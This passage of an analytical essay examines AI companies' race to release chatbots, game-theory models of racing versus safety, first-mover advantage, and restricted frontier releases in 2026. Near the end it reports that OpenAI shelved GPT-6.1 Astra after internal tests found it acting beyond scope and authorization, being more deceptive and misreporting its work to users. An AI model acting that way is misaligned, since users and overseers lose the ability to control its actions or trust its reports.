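Microsoft's record is less clear. Its ethicists and other employees warned in the spring of 2022 that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. The warnings and the October reassignments came before ChatGPT's release, so the release did not cause them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees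 still worked on ethics.

Competitive pressure is clearer in an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in March 2023. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term "just because they got started first", sometimes by only weeks. At Meta, employees circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI projects, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Joelle Pineau, who helped lead Meta's AI research, said the company's priority was still to make the right decisions.

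Later evidence suggests that the pressure lasted. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without the safety report it normally published. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in April that critics considered this a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing some new models from months to days. Some of GPT-4's outside testers had had about six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Testing time alone is therefore a poor measure of care, although people need time to find dangers that nobody has written a test for.

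Developers have also written competition into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The argument for this clause is that one company's strict safeguards protect the public less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead the others to weaken their safeguards too.

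Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026 and no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The change is good evidence that competitors affect even a company that once delayed a chatbot to avoid a race. But it came more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so although it shows that a race exists, it doesn't show what started it.

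### How competition can reduce safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple mathematical model of why developers might take less care when they compete. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of:

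c − s

The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which describes the model, points out that everyone receives 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If there is no disaster, the winning team receives 1 and each other team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind losing if e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

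Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, so it would receive about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it receives (1 − e)s. It will accept defeat only if:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

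Having more teams increases the risk because the best two are then usually closer together. If μ is 4 and e is 1, the average risk is about 23% with two teams and 45% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk with two teams to about 12%. The risk is also higher when skill matters less compared with taking risks. If μ is only 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as by having the highest possible capability, and the risk with two teams rises to 67%.

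Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ = 4 and e = 1, the risk is then zero with two teams and 20% with five. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team that does not know whether the race is close gains less on average from cutting them.

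The model fits the chatbots of 2022 only loosely. It has one winner, and each team chooses only once, whereas Google could respond after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote at OpenAI, considers an endless race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another. Speed remains valuable in such a race as long as leading brings a lasting advantage.

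Askell and colleagues warn that this advantage may not exist. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. If these benefits outweigh those of going first, there is less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Schillace assumed in his email that the benefits of going first were greater, but a company can take risks for an advantage that turns out to be small.

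They list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely:

- developers trust one another
- all of them gain a lot if they cooperate
- a developer loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not
- a developer gains little by exploiting a rival's caution
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates

Some payoffs from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how these conditions work together. Two developers each choose to develop either always safely or always unsafely. Unsafe development is faster but carries a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's payoff.

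| Developer's own choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If p is below about 51%, a developer does better by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. If p is above about 92%, it does better by developing safely. Between these values, it does best by doing whatever it expects its rival to do, so the outcome can depend on trust. At p = 60%, for example, it should develop safely only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will too. The experiment found that falling behind led players to develop unsafely. Google's decisions after ChatGPT fit this pattern, though a game with invented payoffs cannot prove that falling behind caused them.

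### Why hidden models make a slowdown harder

Companies can also speed up or slow down in response to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' full speed. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

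Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and falls at a rate β as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, and if both keep pace with safety, at g(α − β). Starting level with each other and with safety knowledge, both firms are at least as well off keeping pace if:

risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The risk in this formula is an average rate over the whole race. Suppose racing would increase profits by about 10% a year and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Each firm gives up about five percentage points of growth a year by slowing down, which is worthwhile if racing carries more than a 5% annual risk of ending both businesses.

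But the firms may not cooperate even if both would be better off doing so. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk both firms race, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down are both stable, so firms that expect a race can produce one.

A slowdown is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. In a second version of the model, firms deploy a new capability after a fixed delay, and rivals can't see it, nor does it bring profit or risk, until then. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the slowdown build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes breaking it more tempting. OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, which allowed time for safety testing, but delays like this also make it harder for competitors to know whether a promise to slow down is genuine.

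Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms should be more open about their internal capabilities, which seems to contradict *Racing to the precipice*, where information increases the danger. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety levels once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks. In the newer model, firms can respond to what they see, so a firm gains less by breaking a slowdown if its rival will notice quickly.

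### The case for releasing early

In these models, speed is mainly a danger, but an early release can also make later language models safer. For example, users' reports led Microsoft to limit the length of Bing Chat conversations. Some researchers share this view, and OpenAI's iterative deployment is based on it.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that two years of user feedback on its language models had given it a real advantage. Such feedback helps with ordinary mistakes more than with rare dangers, which users may never report.

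ChatGPT may also have prepared people for GPT-4, which might otherwise have been the first chatbot many of them used. The public and governments reacted quickly, and they would hardly have reacted the same way to a paper about a model they couldn't use. By early April 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders had called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, and Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT.

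However, the argument for preparing people assumes that a release gives them more time to prepare than it takes away by speeding up the next model. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, thought that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how people would use and misuse them, and described a "race to the bottom". ChatGPT gave people about three and a half months to get used to chatbots before GPT-4 came out, but it also convinced Google and Meta employees that their companies should hurry. The benefit would have been clearer if rivals had spent those months studying ChatGPT's faults.

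### How much later a popular chatbot would have appeared

Without ChatGPT, another mass-market chatbot would probably have come out about three to six months later. Bing Chat and GPT-4 were both well advanced, and OpenAI had a suitable chatbot that it could have reconsidered releasing at any time. Anthropic also had a working chatbot but was waiting for someone else to go first. A delay of several years is therefore very unlikely.

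The delay could have been longer if OpenAI had at first offered GPT-4 mainly to programmers. Bing had a small share of the search market, and Meta's chatbot and Character.AI had shown that a public release did not guarantee a huge audience. So the first successful chatbot might not have appeared until late 2023, even with strong models available earlier.

Google would probably have waited for another company to succeed first. Raghavan testified that Google was "gradually developing" the technology, as Alba and Nylen reported, but gave no planned release date. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said in May 2026 that he had been surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was and that people liked it anyway. When Smith (2026), in *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, asked him whether Google should have set caution aside and released its own products sooner, Fox said he did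 not think that would have been right. ChatGPT thus showed Google that people would accept a faulty chatbot, which Google's own tests had not shown.

Any other successful chatbot would have shown Google the same thing, and the money and talent already going into language models made some race likely. If Bing Chat had come first and Google had taken as long to respond as it did to ChatGPT, Bard might have opened in late May or June 2023. ChatGPT therefore determined when the race to release chatbots began, which was probably months earlier than it would have been otherwise.

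By December 2025, OpenAI was the company under pressure. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI had declared a "code red" of its own because of Google's Gemini. This is what Askell and colleagues meant by a race without an end, in which the first company to release gets no lasting relief from competition.

### Proposals to slow down together

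In September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis and Musk also supported slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

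Fudenberg and Koh identify hidden progress as a problem, and outside evaluators could make progress harder to hide. But the evaluators would have to report how capable a company's unreleased models were, and rivals would need to learn enough to respond. Checking only that a company follows its own safety rules would not show whether it was pulling ahead of its rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much AI development would slow under a common limit on the computing power used for research on more capable models. In his model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the limit, they take 69 months. If only one laboratory holds back, development slows much less, because its rivals slow down only partially.

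Gan took the assumption of 18 months from a published scenario, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. He also set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose to race at that speed. The 69 months follows from these choices, so it illustrates the argument and is not a forecast. Competition's contribution to the danger is uncertain even within the model. On average, competition explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

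Another proposal relies on insurers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) identifies a race for market share as one reason AI companies may take too little care. He suggests requiring major developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, ideally from an insurer they own together. The insurer could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, so each developer would have a financial reason to be careful even if it did not trust its rivals. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, acknowledges that insurance can also encourage carelessness by covering the losses.

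On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by moving faster. In his model, making every laboratory use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A shared rule on capability research reduces that chance to about 4%.

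## Did releasing first pay?

ChatGPT brought OpenAI a huge audience, which was still the largest of any chatbot in late 2026. OpenAI's other gains were less durable. Anthropic, which launched Claude three and a half months after ChatGPT, overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, and Google's search business kept growing.

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit from entering a market before others. An early chatbot could keep its users through habit or name recognition. Users' feedback could improve the next model, and their subscriptions could help pay for it. Success also makes it easier to hire researchers and raise money. But people can easily switch to another chatbot, and researchers publish their methods or take them to a new employer. A company like Google can also offer its own chatbot to people who already use its other products.

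### Users

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in November that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, were paying customers. That implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, though both the September and November figures come from OpenAI.

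Pichai announced in October that Google's Gemini app, the successor to Bard, had reached one billion users. *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports the count without giving a period, but *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) calls it monthly. A monthly count is plausible because Google had reported 950 million monthly users for the second quarter (*Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*, The Decoder, 2026).

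Weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes more occasional users. Suppose 400 people open an app every week and another 600 open it once a month. The app has 1,000 monthly users but about 550 weekly users, since roughly a quarter of the 600 open it in any given week.

We can still tell that ChatGPT is ahead. An app's weekly users can't outnumber its monthly users, so if Gemini has one billion monthly users, it has at most one billion weekly users, at least 200 million fewer than ChatGPT. The real gap is probably larger, but its size depends on how often people open Gemini and whether the two companies define a user the same way.

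By Rijo's figures, Gemini had about 650 million users a year earlier, and OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in October 2025. Both audiences therefore grew by about half. Google can promote Gemini through its search engine and on Android phones, but this had not visibly shrunk ChatGPT's audience. That is fairly good evidence that habit and a familiar name matter, although people may also have stayed because they liked the product.

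Claude appears to have no comparable published count. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said in June 2026 that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, but OpenAI still needs chips to answer them. It began showing ads in February 2026, and by December they were earning revenue at a rate of about $3 billion a year, or less than $3 for each user who doesn't pay. OpenAI plans to show ads more widely, which may make its audience more valuable, but so far that audience has not made OpenAI the company with the most revenue.

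### Revenue

In mid-August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, above $40 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither figure was audited, and companies can choose how to calculate a run rate. OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

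Both summer run rates are consistent with the revenue later reported for the third quarter. OpenAI's run rate of $40 billion implies $10 billion a quarter, and its revenue was $10 billion, according to a person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's run rate implied about $16 billion, and it reported $17 billion.

A later figure for OpenAI looks wrong. Mills's Axios article of 29 September, *Scoop* (2026), cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. But The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters in October, OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. Mills's sources may have been referring to the projection. The Hindustan Times article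 also gives $50 billion for the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below what OpenAI had expected for the quarter.

The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's figures come from reports of what it told investors, and Anthropic's come from its own disclosures before it sold shares to the public in November.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
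|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic's margin is positive despite the operating loss because the adjusted figure leaves out some costs, such as paying staff in shares.

The comparison exaggerates Anthropic's lead in revenue because the companies record sales through cloud partners differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic counts the full amount of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. If a customer spent $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80.

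This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of the year. If that sum includes everything the cloud companies kept, they kept at most about 19% of revenue. Deducting 19% from third-quarter revenue still leaves Anthropic with $13.7 billion.

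Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator also provides firmer figures than a run rate, because such filings must contain audited annual accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, though results for part of a year may be unaudited. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was mostly an accounting effect of the company's rising value, which increased the cost of honouring notes that investors could convert into shares.

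OpenAI's lead in revenue lasted about three years. In the third quarter of 2025, it took in about $3.4 billion, judging by its reported growth since then. Anthropic took in about $1.4 billion, according to the filing figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) and Financial Express. A year later, Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's.

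According to PYMNTS, The Wall Street Journal partly credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. OpenAI was early in programming too, with the model behind GitHub Copilot in 2021. But software companies can compare models on their own work and switch to a better one fairly easily, so an early start mattered less with them than with people who chat with ChatGPT out of habit.

Anthropic could lose its customers in the same way. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Franzen notes that many customers have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI was cutting prices.

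### Feedback, staff and money

OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to improve GPT-4. Better models could have attracted more users, whose feedback would have improved the models further and given OpenAI a lasting technical lead. But a year after GPT-4 came out, Anthropic, which had far fewer users, presented Claude 3 as an advance on the best available models. Casual conversations may not help much with programming, where a developer can run the code to check whether it works.

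Other developers could also make a model behave like a chatbot cheaply, without having ChatGPT's users, by training it on answers from OpenAI's models. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small version of Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The result followed instructions much better than the original LLaMA but was still far weaker than GPT-4.

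OpenAI could not rely on keeping its staff either. Schulman, one of ChatGPT's developers, moved to Anthropic in 2024, and Murati and Fedus left to start their own companies. ChatGPT's fame probably helped OpenAI recruit, but it is hard to say how much.

The launch more clearly helped OpenAI raise money. Microsoft invested $10 billion about two months later, when few investors had heard of Claude. By 2026 this advantage had largely disappeared. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its stock-market listing and a private sale of shares raised another $107 billion.

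Asianet Newsable lists Microsoft, an early backer of OpenAI, among the buyers in Anthropic's private sale. Google also took part. Its 13.7% stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion at the offer price, so Google also profits when customers choose Claude over Gemini.

### Google's search business

By waiting, Google risked losing search customers to ChatGPT, and by releasing its own chatbot, it risked losing some advertising sales. Despite both risks, its search revenue has grown so far. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that revenue from search and other advertising had grown 19% in a year, after 17% growth in the previous quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 it was about $63 billion, compared with about $39.5 billion in the same quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release.

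Chatbots may still have cost Google some search revenue. That revenue might have grown even faster without them, and its growth slowed to about 12% in the third quarter of 2026. But TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) also reported that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

Clicks on advertisements grew more slowly. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, while the price per click rose 4%. The third-quarter increases in clicks and price together account for the 12% growth in revenue. If searches are growing faster than clicks, AI-written answers may be satisfying people before they reach an advertisement, as Google's executives could have feared in 2021. But a weaker advertising market could have the same effect, and one quarter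 of data is too little to tell which is responsible.

Google had time to add AI to search gradually because its search engine remained popular. By releasing later, it missed the chance to have the best-known chatbot, but it kept its main business.

### Character.AI's early start

Character.AI opened its chatbot before OpenAI did, and investors valued the company at $1 billion in early 2023. But people mostly used the chatbot to talk to fictional characters. Despite the earlier release, it reportedly had about 20 million monthly users by 2024, far fewer than ChatGPT.

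In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired back its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, along with some of their staff. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, and Character.AI began to rely more on other companies' models. Families also sued Character.AI, saying its chatbots had harmed their children, and in late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

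Character.AI's early start paid well for its founders and investors, but it did not give the company a lasting lead in chatbots. Training and serving ever larger models cost more than a start-up without a partner like Microsoft could easily afford. The company had also focused on entertainment, so being early gave it little advantage with people who wanted help with work.

### What a developer loses by coming later

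OpenAI's lasting advantage is its consumer audience, which it won partly because ChatGPT was the first chatbot that was free, easy to use and good at many ordinary tasks. AI21, Meta and Character.AI had all opened models to the public earlier, but none had offered that combination.

Amodei believes Anthropic gave up the lead among consumers by waiting. ChatGPT's continued popularity makes this plausible, but Google also came late and still reached a billion people. Unlike Google, Anthropic had no search engine or phone software to promote Claude with, so it might have remained behind even if it had launched in the summer of 2022.

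This history contradicts the claim in Schillace's Microsoft email that a company could win in the long term by starting only weeks before its rivals. Anthropic and Google released their chatbots months after ChatGPT, and both built very large AI businesses. A developer with enough money to keep going could therefore have spent a few more months on safety testing in 2023 with less harm to its long-term prospects than Schillace assumed.

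However, these cases don't show that a developer could safely wait for years. Both companies followed ChatGPT within four months, counting Bard's release from when it opened to people on a waiting list. Both also had billions of dollars or could raise them, and a poorer company might not have survived the same delay. They also learned from ChatGPT that people wanted a chatbot, which they couldn't have done if every developer had waited.

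Developers are under pressure to release quickly even if the first-mover advantage is weak. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stalled, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2, according to the people quoted in the Hindustan Times article. If customers switch whenever another model is better, a developer may recover from one late release, but it loses sales for as long as its best available model is behind.

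## Why were some of the strongest models of 2026 kept from the public?

OpenAI finished GPT-4 in 2022, about seven months before announcing it. By 2026, developers were announcing their strongest models and then offering them only to selected customers, or to nobody. They mostly gave safety as the reason, especially the models' skill at hacking. The evidence supports this explanation fairly well, though a shortage of chips, fear of copying and pressure from the US government also contributed. Most of the delays lasted between a few days and about two months.

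### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Its security staff had found that the model could, when asked, discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article. Anthropic wanted companies to use Mythos to fix their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

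Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from all public use. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, calls it the first model since GPT-2 to be withheld this way, though Google never opened Meena to the public and DeepMind never opened Gopher. Anthropic already sold its other models to anyone, and it told those customers that it had a much better one they couldn't buy. In 2022, by contrast, it had kept quiet about the first Claude. Its fear was also more specific than OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI could only guess how people might misuse GPT-2.

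R&D World reported that Mythos led on 17 of 18 tests in Anthropic's own document. Its lead over the next-best model was widest on GraphWalks, a test of working with very long texts, where it scored 80 and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks models to fix problems in real software, it scored 77.8%, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It led GPT-5.4 by only 2.4 points on problems from the US mathematics olympiad, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.2 points on a set of difficult science questions. R&D World's table has no score from OpenAI or Google for eight of the tests.

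Anthropic also placed Mythos well above the trend of its earlier models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the writer Ramez Naam calculated that Mythos had moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, but that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted the comparison meant much. Mythos was a frontier model either way, but it is less certain how far ahead it was of the models the public could use.

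Outsiders could not easily check the claims about hacking, because the early reports came from Anthropic and its partners. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with traditional programs that search software for flaws. Anthropic had also not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. These are fair complaints about how useful Mythos was to defenders, but weaker objections to keeping it private, since an attacker needs only a few real flaws.

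The restriction also partly failed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, when an unauthorised group gained access to the model, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. A restricted release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but each additional partner increases the risk of unauthorised access.

### A public version with more safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and replaced Mythos Preview with the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Both new models run on the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a potentially dangerous request about biology, chemistry or computer security, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions,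 according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, and admitted that the classifiers would also catch some harmless questions.

Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 10.75 on a test of how far a model can get in attacking Google's Chrome browser, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the classifiers work, somebody who asks Fable for help with such an attack gets the abilities of Opus 4.8, which scored about half as high as Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5, limits access to advanced Mythos model* described this approach as separating capability from access.

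In October, Amodei gave a longer figure for the delay, saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Tech Trenches gives the months as February to June, so Amodei was counting from before the announcement. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He was defending his company's record shortly before its stock-market listing, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when the model was ready. Some of those months would have gone into ordinary testing.

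### Whether Muse Spark was comparable

Meta released a model called Muse Spark to the public on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos. The models weren't comparable, so the two decisions are less opposed than they look. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on its general index, according to R&D World, compared with 57 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and 53 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos had beaten Opus 4.6 by 24 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 55 on the olympiad problems.

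Muse Spark was near the frontier of public models but slightly weaker than three that people could already use, so Meta gave attackers little new by releasing it. The release therefore doesn't show whether Meta would have released a model like Mythos.

### The models of September

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra only briefly. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. On 3 September, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT users access within days, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had followed Astra with two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, by late September.

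Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave cybersecurity teams access first. Its Fairwind programme vetted organisations, let only approved teams use the model and prohibited them from sharing or reselling access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. These teams got the model without its usual limits on hacking. Google said a model this capable needed a phased release, and it planned to use the first group's experience to improve the safeguards.

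In Google's own comparison, Argon led outright on 12 of 18 tests, GPT-6 Astra on three and Claude Opus 5.5 on two, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Argon did best on legal and financial work. Astra was 10.5 points ahead on two technical tests, and the two models tied on repairing security flaws. So Google was restricting a model that was roughly as good at repairing security flaws as Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, though the public version of Astra had limits.

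Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to programmers, businesses and paying subscribers around the world. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that people using the free version of Gemini still couldn't get it. This was a public release because Google no longer vetted and chose the users, but they now had to pay, whereas ChatGPT had been free to everyone in 2022.

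OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" or in how it reported its work to the user (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes misreported what it had done (cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

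According to Jain, a model that stops to ask permission at every difficulty is safer but gets less done, which OpenAI calls laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so it kept working when it should have checked with the user. The safety reason for withholding the model is hard to separate from a commercial one, because customers would not want a model that does unauthorised work on their computers and then gives a false account of it. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported that OpenAI gave no new release date.

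The table shows what had happened to these models by early December 2026.

| Model | Announced | First outside users | Public release | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 partners | None | Replaced by Mythos 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Anyone | 9 June, suspended days later | Public again as Fable 5.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Vetted organisations | None | Restricted, now Mythos 5.2 |
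| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | A few vetted partners | July | Superseded by GPT-6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Selected organisations | September | Public, with limits on hacking |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Vetted security teams | Mid-October, paid | Public for paying users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September, as shelved | Nobody | None | No release date |

Reports disagree about whether the public could use Mythos 5.2, the latest Mythos model. Anthropic's *Announcements* dates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, calls both publicly available. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic, says only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. Freedom Bunker's account is more likely, since it fits how Anthropic treated Mythos 5 and the purpose of having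 two versions.

### Safety and the other motives

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote after the Mythos announcement that the best models might no longer be public in the way people were used to. He expected a combination of limited computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety to cause this. All four could have affected Mythos.

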